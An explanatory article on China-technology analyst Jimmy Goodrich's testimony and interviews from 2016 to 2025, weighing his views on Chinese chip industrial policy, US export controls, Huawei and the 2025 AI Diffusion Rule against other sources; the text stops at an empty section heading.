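# Jimmy Goodrich's appearances on the ChinaTalk podcast and in other interviews

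## Goodrich's career and his interviews for the chip industry, to 2023

Jimmy Goodrich is an analyst of Chinese technology who has worked mostly on semiconductors. He consults for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, and is a senior fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). For about a decade, congressional commissions, journalists and podcast hosts have asked him how good China's chip industry is and how American export controls affect it. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. In January 2025 he appeared on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, to discuss one such rule.

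People consult Goodrich partly because of where he has worked. He speaks Mandarin and spent seven years in China's technology sector. New America lists him as Cisco Systems' director for greater China government affairs in Beijing, with earlier posts at the consultancy APCO Worldwide and the Beijing-based United States Information Technology Office, where he later sat on the executive committee. He moved to Washington in 2012, according to The Conference Board's *Jimmy Goodrich*, and directed China policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. In 2015 he joined the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), where he became vice president for global policy and stayed for nearly a decade. SIA lobbies for the chip industry, and its members account for 99% of the US industry by revenue (Isaacs, 2025, *Testimony of David Isaacs*). According to IGCC's *Jimmy Goodrich*,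 he played a key role in winning the $52 billion for chips in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

Until he left SIA, Goodrich spoke for companies that wanted to keep selling to China. His long podcast conversations came after he left. According to IGCC, he still advises technology firms, venture capital firms and investors, so he has not quite become a disinterested scholar.

His main appearances, with the form in which each is on record, are these:

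- 27 April 2016, as SIA vice president: testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. USCC (2016) published a full transcript and his written statement.
- 6 November 2017, for SIA: a talk on China's chip investment, known from the abstract that the Potomac Institute (2017) issued beforehand.
- 2 November 2020, for SIA: a panel at the Asia Society's Northern California centre. A 90-minute recording is in the society's video gallery, under Asia Society's *Semiconductors in the U.S.-China Tech Dispute* (2020).
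- March 2021, for SIA: an interview with JW Insights (ijiwei), a Chinese outlet that covers the chip industry, and a second, undated one on reshoring. Both have short English summaries.
- 4 November 2022, for SIA: a web panel on the new export controls, which a trade news site reported with quotations.
- 2 December 2024, as senior adviser to RAND: a conversation for the Hoover Institution, with transcript and video.
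- January 2025, also as a RAND adviser: the ChinaTalk episode on the AI Diffusion Rule, with transcript.
- 27 January 2025: an event on Huawei at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

CSIS also lists shorter press appearances from 2024, including in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* in February and on the broadcaster CNA in November.

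### Chips and the controls on them

Making a chip takes several kinds of work, done by different firms in different countries. A designer such as Nvidia or Huawei works out the circuit, and a contract manufacturer prints it on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan dominates contract manufacturing, and SMIC is China's largest contract manufacturer. Memory makers supply the chips that hold data, and equipment makers supply the machines that everyone else depends on. China can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another, so asking whether it has "caught up" in general rarely gets a useful answer.

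An AI accelerator, a chip that does the calculations for AI models, sits idle whenever data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor, solves that problem. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the HBM market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

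A "7-nanometre" process is a generation of chip manufacturing. The number once described a real dimension on the chip but is now a label. A smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area, so the chip does more work for the same electricity. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells and that China cannot buy. SMIC reaches 7 nanometres with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure makes production take longer and adds another chance of a defect.

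The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has tightened the rules in three rounds. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of American equipment for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. It also limited the work Americans could do for those plants. The October 2023 update restricted the slightly slower chips Nvidia had made to comply with the first limits, and it covered purchases by Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Neither round stopped China from buying large quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

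The third round, in December 2024, closed that gap. BIS limited the data a memory stack may move to 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, which in practice allows HBM2, a type from 2016, and blocks everything newer. It also added equipment for making HBM and for multipatterning to the controls, and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A chipmaking machine built in another country can now fall under US rules if it contains even one chip made with American equipment, although BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

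### What he said for SIA

The 2016 hearing is the fullest record of Goodrich as an industry spokesman. He told the commissioners that China had announced chip plans before, but this one had money behind it. A national fund held $21 billion and local funds about $25 billion more, and Chinese companies had made or proposed more than 30 purchases of foreign chip firms since 2014. The plan called for world leadership in every part of the industry by 2030. Goodrich warned that overcapacity might follow. By his rough figures for LED lighting, solar and wind, Chinese state-backed capacity had grown from nothing to a quarter of the world total, and average operating margins had fallen from 25% to 5%. Some LED makers had eventually sold themselves to Chinese buyers.

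His proposals were mild by comparison. He said governments and companies should encourage China to build its industry within the global supply chain and on market terms, and Washington should spend more on early-stage research. When Commissioner Wessel asked what technology the United States should hold back, Goodrich talked about tariffs and ownership rules but didn't name any technology. He thought there was very little anyone could do to stop China's chip industry from growing. By his estimate, the industry had 3% of the world market and could meet 9% of China's demand.

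Chairman Shea pointed out that the written statement attributed its criticisms of Beijing to unnamed "industry experts", and asked whether Goodrich was holding back. Goodrich replied that SIA took "a little bit of a middle ground" because the policy was too new to judge. That was fair in 2016, but it was also convenient for an association whose members counted China as their largest market. Later, Commissioner Tobin said she could not see why Americans should care about integrating China into the supply chain at all. When Goodrich began to answer "from our perspective", she interrupted with "From your association", and he accepted the correction. Everything he said in public before leaving SIA should likewise be read as coming from the association's perspective.

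His November 2017 talk was on the same subject, but with a larger figure, nearly $150 billion of Chinese investment since 2014 in new plants, foreign technology and engineers. According to the abstract, the talk would cover the results so far in logic, memory and compound semiconductors, and what US industry was doing to keep up.

At the Asia Society in 2020, Goodrich shared a panel with Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, after a keynote by Dan Wang, then a technology analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics. The society's written account, *Semiconductors in the U.S.-China Tech Dispute*, does not record the position of any of the three. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". That view is very different from SIA's, though the article appeared six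 years after the panel.

The JW Insights interview of March 2021 came about a week after President Biden ordered a review of American supply chains, when Chinese companies were hoping for relief from Trump-era restrictions. Deng Yingshan (邓颖珊) reports in *ijiwei Talk EP36* that Goodrich told this audience China's market was crucial to the United States, under a headline stating that the US industry "must run through China". In the other interview, JW Insights asked him whether subsidies for domestic plants were pulling the American industry out of the global supply chain. The English summary gives only the questions, but his 2016 statement does give the association's general view that no chip firm had ever thrived outside the global system.

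An SIA bulletin to members in October 2022 named Goodrich as a contact for questions about that month's export controls. On 4 November he criticised the controls in public, saying they would make American companies less competitive unless allies adopted similar rules, and that the allies were not yet "on board". Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (2022) quotes him predicting a "de-Americanization" of intellectual property and supply chains. He said a multinational deciding where to develop its technology would look to Singapore, Malaysia, India or Australia, and "probably not the United States at this point." He added that some firms expected to lose between $1 billion and $2.5 billion in revenue.

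In these remarks, Goodrich objected that the United States had acted alone, but he did not dispute that the controls had a security purpose. SIA went further in 2023, when a new round of controls was expected. It asked for continued access to the Chinese market and warned that more restrictions could undermine the CHIPS Act, the South China Morning Post reported. The statement was SIA's, not Goodrich's own, but he handled trade policy towards China for the association.

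### Do Chinese sales pay for American research?

All of this rests on one economic argument. A chip company spends its research money years before it sells the product, and SIA (2017) put research at 18.5% of the industry's revenue. (Goodrich told the 2016 hearing that firms reinvest 19% of their "profits", but he must have meant revenue, which is a far larger sum.) Overseas markets make up more than 80% of US chip sales, according to SIA (2024), and in 2016 China alone accounted for nearly 33% of demand for the American industry's products. The argument is that losing Chinese sales would shrink the research budget and, after some years, the technical lead that the controls exist to protect. It also holds that a unilateral ban would do further damage, because China would buy the machine from a Japanese or Korean competitor, which could then spend the money on its own research.

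The logic is sound, but how much it proves depends on how much revenue the controls remove, and the industry's figures are less alarming than its language. If a company lost $2.5 billion in sales, the top of the range Goodrich gave, and cut research in strict proportion, at 18.5% of sales, the cut would be about $460 million. That is a substantial sum for one firm, but far less than the effect of losing a third of the market, which nobody had proposed. CSIS lists protecting American revenue, by letting sales of less advanced chips continue, as one of the three aims of the controls. The argument is stronger when the rules cover older technology, which sells in larger volumes. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) made that narrower case about older chipmaking equipment three weeks before the October rules came out.

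The best reply to the industry comes from Goodrich's own testimony. He wrote in his statement that Chinese policy might gradually shut out foreign chips "as competing domestic products emerge". If Beijing means to build a complete domestic industry by 2030, the Chinese revenue is temporary whatever Washington does. A company that sells machines to its future replacement earns research money now but loses the market sooner. This objection is weak for ordinary chips, which customers use up in phones and cars, but it seems to me hard to answer for chipmaking equipment, which goes on producing the substitutes for years.

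Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in late summer 2023, gave evidence to both supporters and critics of export controls. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* reports that SMIC had made the phone's processor on a second-generation 7-nanometre process without EUV. CSIS called the chip a legitimate breakthrough and noted that the Trump administration had intended its controls to stop Huawei and SMIC at 10 nanometres. That fits what Goodrich had said in 2016 about the limits of what outsiders could prevent. But SMIC relied on imported deep ultraviolet machines, and industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had used shell companies to keep buying American equipment. Supporters can therefore argue, with some justification, that the controls had been too loose to show whether strict ones would work.

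Goodrich's 2022 warning about allies and relocation has held up rather better. CSIS found in December 2024 that American equipment makers had greatly expanded production outside the United States over five years so that they could keep shipping to China within the letter of the law. Its example is a plant in Malaysia, one of the countries Goodrich had named. However, he was talking about where firms would develop technology, not where they assemble machines, and the five years began before the October rules. Washington responded with the December 2024 provision, which extends its controls to foreign-built machines. McGuire (2025) told Congress that such extraterritorial controls have worked, and that the United States should suspend the allies' exemptions until their own rules match. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls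 can delay China but only sustained investment at home can keep the United States ahead, which is closer to the old SIA position.

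## The Hoover Institution conversation of December 2024

By late 2024 Goodrich was advising RAND and giving longer interviews on subjects beyond trade. In August he discussed Beijing's political and economic rhetoric on IGCC's podcast, in the episode *Gray Rhinos and Black Swans* (2024). On 2 December he talked to Elizabeth Economy, a China scholar who hosts a podcast for the Hoover Institution at Stanford. BIS announced its third round of controls that day, but neither mentioned it, so his remarks on export controls concern the earlier rules.

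Economy asked how anyone could tell who was winning. She cited an Australian think tank's count that put China ahead in 37 of 44 crucial technologies, judged by the quality of its research. Goodrich answered that a country also has to put a technology to use. The US Department of Energy paid for much of the original work on solar cells and modern batteries, and China now dominates the production of both. He thought national power in AI, too, depended on both invention and adoption. He also distrusted rankings. He said two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same figures on patents or graduates, and the only remedy is to visit factories and study one industry at a time.

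Economy then raised the investor Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 prediction that China would eventually win in AI, largely because of its data, heavier investment, entrepreneurs, engineers, and huge internet companies. Goodrich thought Lee had been right to expect an American lead in hardware but wrong about data, because American companies draw on data from the whole world, while Chinese companies rely mostly on China's closed internet. He said China had led in facial recognition because its police bought enormous numbers of cameras. He said the United States had invented large language models but China was "very close behind," and he named DeepSeek among the innovative firms some weeks before most Americans had heard of it.

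### Beijing's targets and the provinces' money

In Goodrich's account, the central government sets a distant target and deliberately says little about how to reach it. He gives the example of the 2014 chip plan, which had a 2030 deadline. Governors, mayors, local financing companies and the heads of state firms work out the rest and hand out much of the cash. Some of the companies that benefit don't know they are part of a plan. They entered the business because it looked profitable, and the policy made it easier for them to raise money.

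The Chinese state may fund two or three chip companies to make the same product, or four or five in supercomputing, and choose the best later. Goodrich said this wastes a lot of money, more or less by design. He called China a "venture capital state", a term he had borrowed, because a few winners justify the whole portfolio. American officials have less room to fail, and he thought one failure like that of Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee, could break the political consensus behind industrial policy. Economy pointed out that Americans tolerate failure in private venture capital, and Goodrich agreed.

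The comparison with venture capital fails when it is time to exit. Venture funds sell their stakes in the winners and let the losers close, but Goodrich himself said that China "doesn't know how to exit their investments". He also said that private money had dried up after the pandemic and the crackdown on internet companies, leaving the government as the main backer of Chinese venture funds. Private investors want a return in five or ten years, but officials want factories and jobs in their districts, so they have good reason to keep failing companies open.

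Goodrich thought one possible advantage of public money is that the state can wait for difficult technologies that private investors avoid. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), Beijing launched a national venture fund in late 2025 that may mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) and can wait fifteen to twenty years for results. But the older national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has been slow to spend its third round of $47 billion because earlier corruption scandals made officials cautious, which suggests that the tolerance for waste Goodrich described has limits, at least among those who approve the spending.

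### Taiwan, South Korea and the stake in TSMC

Goodrich preferred the approach Taiwan and South Korea had taken. Their governments backed private managers at companies such as TSMC and Samsung, protected the companies while they were weak, and reduced support once they succeeded. He said Taiwan's government had owned 48.5% of TSMC at the start and remained a patient shareholder for more than two decades. It also gave tax credits for factory equipment for 20 years.

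His figure is almost exact. James writes in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* that the government fund provided 48.3% of the first $48 million and the Dutch company Philips 27.5%. The rest came from Taiwanese companies "who had their arms twisted by the government". TSMC began production in a plant leased from Taiwan's industrial research institute, using the institute's processes, and its founder, Morris Chang, had moved to Taiwan to run that institute. At its founding, TSMC therefore looked more like a Chinese state project than Goodrich's contrast suggests.

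The later history fits Goodrich's account better. TSMC's sales grew almost ninefold between 1990 and 1994, the year it went public. But the state never fully withdrew. TSMC's 2025 annual report still lists the government's National Development Fund as a 6.38% shareholder, and the fund has a representative on the ten-member board. Goodrich said only that Taiwan had reduced its investment, which is correct. But he also said it did so "as soon as" TSMC succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the state's two decades as a patient investor.

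Based on this, he advised Washington to keep supporting a company such as Intel when it struggles, never to take a controlling share, and to plan its exit in advance. The advice is sensible, but he had lobbied for the CHIPS Act and was asking for patience with a programme he had helped to create.

### Huawei and the "whole of nation" model

Goodrich thought China usually made the mistake of giving most of the money to state-owned groups and very little to companies like Tencent and Alibaba. Over the previous five or six years, however, Beijing had begun to talk of a new "whole of nation" approach that included private companies. His best example was Huawei, which contributed management, research and an understanding of the market, and worked with SMIC and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He doubted that China had really learned the lesson, and thought Huawei might be "a one off".

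*Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024), published eight months before the interview, is a good check on this. Goodrich's own institute, IGCC, published it jointly with the Berlin institute MERICS, but Hmaidi worked from her own Chinese and Western sources. She describes "national teams", each led by a large private or state-owned company, with Huawei leading the one for chip manufacturing. Huawei had reportedly received $30 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments since 2021 to build chip plants or help others build them. It was involved in five such plants, none under its own name, and its investment arm put money into 28 chip-related companies in 2021 alone.

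That supports Goodrich's description, but Hmaidi's evidence counts against calling it a "one off". Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly also been assigned a task, developing processors based on RISC-V, an open-source design standard that American controls cannot easily restrict. So the principle had spread to other private companies before Goodrich spoke. But their roles are much narrower than Huawei's, and Alibaba was still building chips compatible with ARM, the established British standard.

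Later accounts make Huawei's position look even more unusual. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret government project in Shenzhen that has built a prototype EUV machine, with Huawei coordinating companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers on the effort. American Affairs counts roughly two thousand companies in Huawei's network. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* gives the example of a packaging supplier that can now replace TSMC's service at about a tenth of the capacity. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, July 2026) reported that Huawei was planning a memory plant with the Shenzhen company SwaySure and the government. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats an allegation, which Huawei denies,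 that the company now controls at least eleven plants.

Some of this partnership is strained. American Affairs reports that SMIC gave Huawei most of its advanced capacity under pressure from central authorities, and that other chip companies resent Huawei for poaching their engineers. The industry ministry and the Big Fund think Huawei has too much influence, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency support Huawei. The boundary between Huawei, a private company, and the state is also unclear. The equipment maker SiCarrier belongs to Shenzhen's network of city-backed firms, but Doug O'Laughlin of the research firm SemiAnalysis called it "functionally an arm of Huawei" in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, a 2025 episode without Goodrich.

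Hmaidi compares Huawei to Samsung. If the comparison holds, China has copied the first half of the South Korean model Goodrich admired by backing a capable private company, but nobody has yet seen Beijing try the second half and withdraw. Resentment inside the industry makes a second Huawei in chips unlikely, so Goodrich's doubt about a repeat was reasonable, even if the policy behind it was broader than he allowed.

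### "Only as good as the ones you enforce"

Economy asked whether the controls would widen the gap in AI. Goodrich thought it was too early to know, because the October 2022 package was two years old and a company needs two or three years just to design a new chip. China had also stockpiled, smuggled in chips and obtained production from TSMC. "Your rules are only as good as the ones you enforce," he said, and he thought enforcement had been lacking under the last couple of administrations. When Economy asked what he wished the Biden administration had done differently on China, he again named enforcement. He said a government that spends months on a rule, and uses up political capital with allies and industry, has to be committed to implementing it. Two years earlier, speaking for SIA, he had complained that the controls were unilateral.

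Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, largely concedes the point about resources. He told The Wire China in 2026 that about 175 federal officers could not stop someone from smuggling a chip that was made abroad and first exported legally. But he called smuggling "a little drip here, a little drip there" and doubted that it brings China the volume it needs.

Stockpiling before a ban is not an enforcement failure. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before any ban on them. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel blamed Washington for signalling the ban nine months ahead. More inspectors would have made no difference, because no rule yet prohibited the purchases. TSMC's production for Huawei is a much better example of what Goodrich meant, since the 2020 restrictions on Huawei were already supposed to prevent it.

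The danger in Goodrich's argument is that anyone who blames weak enforcement for every disappointing result can never be shown wrong about the controls themselves. One way to test the argument is to compare goods that are easy to move with goods that aren't. An EUV machine weighs 180 tons, and ASML, the only seller, says it has never sold one to a customer in China. After years of work, with help from former ASML engineers and second-hand parts, the Shenzhen prototype produced light but no working chips. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. AI chips are small and pass through many hands, and China obtained them in large numbers. This pattern fits Goodrich's argument, although EUV machines are also much harder to copy than most things on the control list.

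The dispute was still unsettled in 2026, after a full design cycle. American Affairs said the choke-point strategy had failed, while Estevez maintained that it was still working. American Affairs judges the strategy by how fast Chinese toolmakers are improving, while Estevez looks at whether China can make chips as good as Nvidia's.

### Did the controls make China self-sufficient faster?

Economy raised the standard criticism that China was already committed to making its own chips, but the controls had forced it to move faster and invest more. Goodrich replied that China had been investing in "every single one" of the restricted areas before the controls, including equipment, materials, software, AI chips and memory. He accepted that the spending had since grown in intensity and scope, but said it was hard to tell whether the controls or the general breakdown in relations had caused the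 increase. He had already acknowledged that even narrow controls signal to Beijing that it should "double down".

Estevez is much more certain. He told The Wire China that nothing Washington did would have changed China's course, though he was defending his own policy. The dates partly support him. China has been investing in chips through the Big Fund since 2014, long before the October 2022 rules, and has put in more than 686 billion yuan, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*. The EUV effort supports him less, because it belongs to a six-year programme that began around 2019. That was before the 2022 controls, but after Washington had started pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales, and in the same year that it blacklisted Huawei.

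Goodrich can be right that China was already investing in everything and still not answer the stronger version of the charge, which is that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. A subsidy pays a company to build a chipmaking machine, but it doesn't make a chip plant willing to risk its output on that machine. In 2020 China made only 16% of the chips it used, against a target of 40%, so money had clearly not been enough. American Affairs argues that Chinese plants would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools if they could still have bought American ones. Once they couldn't, the toolmakers AMEC and Naura got into the country's leading plants and learned from daily production there. Fuller (2021) had similarly predicted that the wider the sanctions, the more willing companies would be to help China build substitutes.

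To separate the two causes, one would need to compare how the share of Chinese-made tools changed after each rule in controlled categories and in similar categories that Washington left alone. The share should grow more in the controlled categories if the controls were responsible, and by about the same amount in both if Beijing's plans or the general hostility were. Metrology equipment, which measures and inspects chips, might serve as the comparison group, since Patel says the US barely controls it.

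Comparing two Chinese memory makers is another way to test whether the controls led chipmakers to buy Chinese tools. YMTC, which makes flash memory, lost access to American tools in 2022, while CXMT, which makes the DRAM used in computers, kept it until January 2025. YMTC now has an entirely domestic production line, according to American Affairs. If CXMT bought few Chinese tools until its own supply stopped, that would be strong evidence that the controls caused the switch. If it switched at the same pace as YMTC, the evidence would be weaker, though CXMT may have seen what happened to YMTC and prepared early. Data from late 2025 onwards would be less useful, because officials then began informally rejecting most proposals for new plants with less than 50% domestic equipment.

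*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) makes a similar comparison for patents, between technology fields that American restrictions affected and fields they did not. American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields relative to the others. The restrictions also appear to have reduced Chinese companies' filings abroad, which the study tentatively attributes to weaker incentives to innovate once the American market shrank. These findings suggest the opposite of acceleration, but a company that no longer expects to sell in America has little reason to patent there, whatever it is inventing, and patents are weak evidence of which machines a Chinese plant buys. The method has a weakness here too, because Washington restricted the fields that mattered most to both governments, and Beijing might have pushed those hardest anyway.

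On present evidence, the controls probably did speed up the purchase of Chinese equipment, though the ambition and much of the money came earlier. That doesn't make the controls a failure, because a country can try much harder to build its own machines and still end up behind where it would have been if it had kept buying them. The people who described the EUV project to Reuters also said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

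## The ChinaTalk episode of January 2025 on the AI Diffusion Rule

Six weeks after the Hoover conversation, Goodrich was defending the AI Diffusion Rule, which was aimed at the enforcement problem he had complained about there. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, to control how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, released an emergency episode about it. The Play Podcasts directory dates the episode 15 January and lists its length as 62 minutes.

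Schneider's guests were Goodrich; Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis; Lennart Heim, who studied AI computing power at RAND; and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the chip industry. In the transcript, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Heim explains the rule, Goodrich does most of the defending, and Patel and Schneider raise most of the difficulties. BIS later decided to rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

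### Three tiers

Heim explained that tier one was the United States and 18 friendly countries, which faced no limit on the number of advanced chips they could buy. Tier three was China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which still could not buy any. Tier two was everyone else, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at roughly 120 countries. Most of them had not needed a licence before, though Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and some others had needed one since October 2023. In tier two the rule covered only data-centre chips at about the level of Nvidia's A100 or above. The rule also introduced controls on the weights, or the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but only for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

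A small buyer in tier two could buy up to 1,700 H100 equivalents without an individual licence. At Heim's price of about $30,000 a chip, that many would cost roughly $50 million. A larger buyer needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached a cap of about 50,000. A company that wanted still more had to become a "validated end user", which meant that BIS vetted its security and its ties to China in advance, and that it reported twice a year where its chips were.

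Heim's round numbers match the legal text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. BIS measured computing power in units of "total processing performance" and allowed each buyer 26.9 million units per calendar year and each country 790 million in total from 2025 to 2027. If 26.9 million units are 1,700 H100s, one H100 is about 15,800 units and the country cap is about 49,900 chips. The US government could double the cap for a country whose government gave it formal assurances.

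There were two kinds of validated status. A company based in a tier-one country, such as Microsoft, could apply for universal status and then build in any tier-two country, within limits on how it distributed its chips across countries. A tier-two company, such as G42 in the UAE, could get only national status, one country at a time.

For example, an American company with universal status and one million H100 equivalents must keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in tier one as a whole, including the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in tier two but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four tier-two countries to use the full 250,000. The limits are percentages of the company's total, so they rise as it grows. To put 100,000 in Saudi Arabia, it would need about 1.43 million altogether. Once it reaches the 25% limit for tier two,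 it must add three chips in tier one for every chip it adds in tier two.

Heim assumed that officials had picked percentages the industry already met, with more than half of the world's AI computing power in the United States and more than three quarters in tier one. If so, the rule would have roughly preserved the existing distribution.

The 70,000 in the example is above the country cap, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that chips belonging to validated end users don't count against the cap. National companies had their own allowance, which by the same conversion started at about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 and rose to about 320,000 by 2027. A tier-two country could therefore host far more than 50,000 if BIS had approved the companies that owned the extra chips.

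### A "natural evolution"

Miller said the rule could be seen as a major escalation or as the normal next step. Goodrich chose the second and called it "a natural evolution". After three rounds of controls on chips and memory, the remaining problem was diversion, which included smuggling chips and renting computing power outside China, as companies like ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, were doing. BIS had few inspectors and no list of where the data centres and chips were, so they were very hard to find and check.

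Goodrich said BIS had hinted at this in October 2023, when it asked companies for other ways to prevent diversion and mentioned on-chip controls, which are features built into a chip to restrict or report its use. The industry's reaction was "pretty lukewarm". Without such features, he argued, the government needed to know where the chips were at all times, and only "a scheme like this" could provide that information.

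Goodrich also cited a faked data centre as evidence. He said that, according to reports he didn't name, Nvidia had inspected sites only once to confirm that its chips were installed, and the operators had then packed up the whole data centre and shipped it out. He compared this to a Looney Tunes cartoon.

Malaysia was the main example of the problem. Patel said it had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it belonged to Microsoft and Oracle, and he thought Oracle's share was probably for ByteDance. Much of the rest was for ByteDance directly and for other Chinese companies. Goodrich also mentioned YTL Power, which was building just across the border from Singapore. It had announced a big project with Nvidia and another with GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator, on adjacent sites.

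Having Chinese neighbours is a good reason for an inspection, but it doesn't show that anyone has diverted a chip. When Miller asked whether 20% or 80% of the chips going to tier two were being diverted, Goodrich said "no one really knows", because only chip suppliers and the firms that assemble servers see the figures. He pointed to spikes in sales to Southeast Asia in 2023 and 2024, but accepted that the region was building data centres to meet real demand.

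That uncertainty is a strong argument for making companies report where their chips are, but a much weaker one for limiting how many they can send. BIS could have required a register and repeated inspections of large installations without limiting quantities. The technical option had not entirely disappeared either, since companies seeking national status had to show that they could verify their chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

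The rule also restricted rented computing power less than the Malaysian example might suggest. Heim said early in the episode that it didn't cover remote access. The legal text was slightly stricter, since it barred validated companies from training a model above the 10^26 threshold for a customer from outside tier one without permission. But they could still rent out chips for inference, or running a trained model, so ByteDance could have kept much of its business in Malaysia.

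Goodrich himself wondered whether the scheme was "doable" and whether the Commerce Department could run something so large. BIS would have had to track allocations for most of the world, decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and review chip counts for individual facilities twice a year. Heim gave the best answer. He expected one approval to replace many separate licences, so that officials could concentrate on the largest shipments. Outside assessors would also certify each company's security every year. That might work well for Microsoft, but smugglers had no reason to apply for validated status when they could order 1,700 chips under the exemption. The exemption only required the buyer to sign a certificate, which anyone willing to build a fake data centre would presumably falsify.

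### Where the data centres should be

Goodrich argued separately for the limits on location, pointing to what had happened in chip manufacturing. He said the American share had fallen from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%, as Taiwan, South Korea, China and Singapore paid companies billions to build factories, and the United States was now spending billions to recover. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had more than a trillion dollars and wanted data centres. He said technology executives kept making "kiss the ring" trips to their conferences because of the money and not because the region had many users. He feared that in ten years Americans would find their AI in a desert, under governments friendly with Russia and China.

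The comparison with chip factories is only partly convincing. Heim estimated that most AI computing power was still in the United States and that electricity supply was limiting new data centres there. Patel said the West didn't have enough data-centre space for all the chips that couldn't go abroad, so Nvidia would lose some sales outright. "You can't reshore everything," he said. Schneider said the policy needed easier permits for power plants, which Biden had tried to provide in an accompanying executive order.

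Schneider's larger objection was that the rule broke a promise. Biden's officials had described their China policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and no attempt to hold back China's economy. Schneider said that the new rule made sense only if AI also mattered for economic growth, and that it would constrain the growth of countries that weren't adversaries. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, also saw a break with the "small yard" policy in the interview *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) similarly describes how a simple line around China and a few other countries became a "sweeping, interventionist framework".

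Miller replied that foreigners could still use American models over the internet. Schneider wasn't sure that settled it, since Washington might be keeping "an off switch for the future". Heim agreed that cloud providers can cut off access.

Goodrich didn't answer the charge directly, and his comments tend to support it because they describe economic aims. He expected data centres to create demand for energy, water, concrete and steel, which he called "a huge net positive" for the United States and its allies, and he praised Washington for planning to stay ahead at the start of an industrial revolution. He was right that the rule extended an existing legal framework, since BIS reused its control category for AI chips, but the rule's purpose was much broader than that of the earlier controls.

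He was much less impressed by other countries' plans for data centres. He said some sovereign AI projects had real demand but others were "somewhat questionable", and the rule might lead governments to reconsider spending $5–10 billion on them instead of on health care or schools. Thailand, he said, would gain more from spending $5 billion on getting its banks, utilities and hospitals to use AI than on building its own data centres. This follows from what he had told Economy about the importance of adoption. It is harder to reconcile with his enthusiasm for the concrete and steel in American data centres, which Thailand would get too, on a smaller scale.

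The risk that Washington could switch off access is a better reason for sovereign AI than any he considered. A government that rents everything from Amazon depends on Washington's goodwill and may reasonably pay something to avoid that. Schneider mentioned another reason, from an article by Kevin Xu. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund that had run its own servers for 15 years, and Xu thought this experience helped explain why DeepSeek trained models so efficiently. Goodrich replied to such worries that the rule didn't stop anyone from building in tier two and only added steps. For a $5 billion project, those steps would be substantial. If half the money went on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy about 83,000, well above the country cap, so the owner would need validated status.

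### The Livermore comparison

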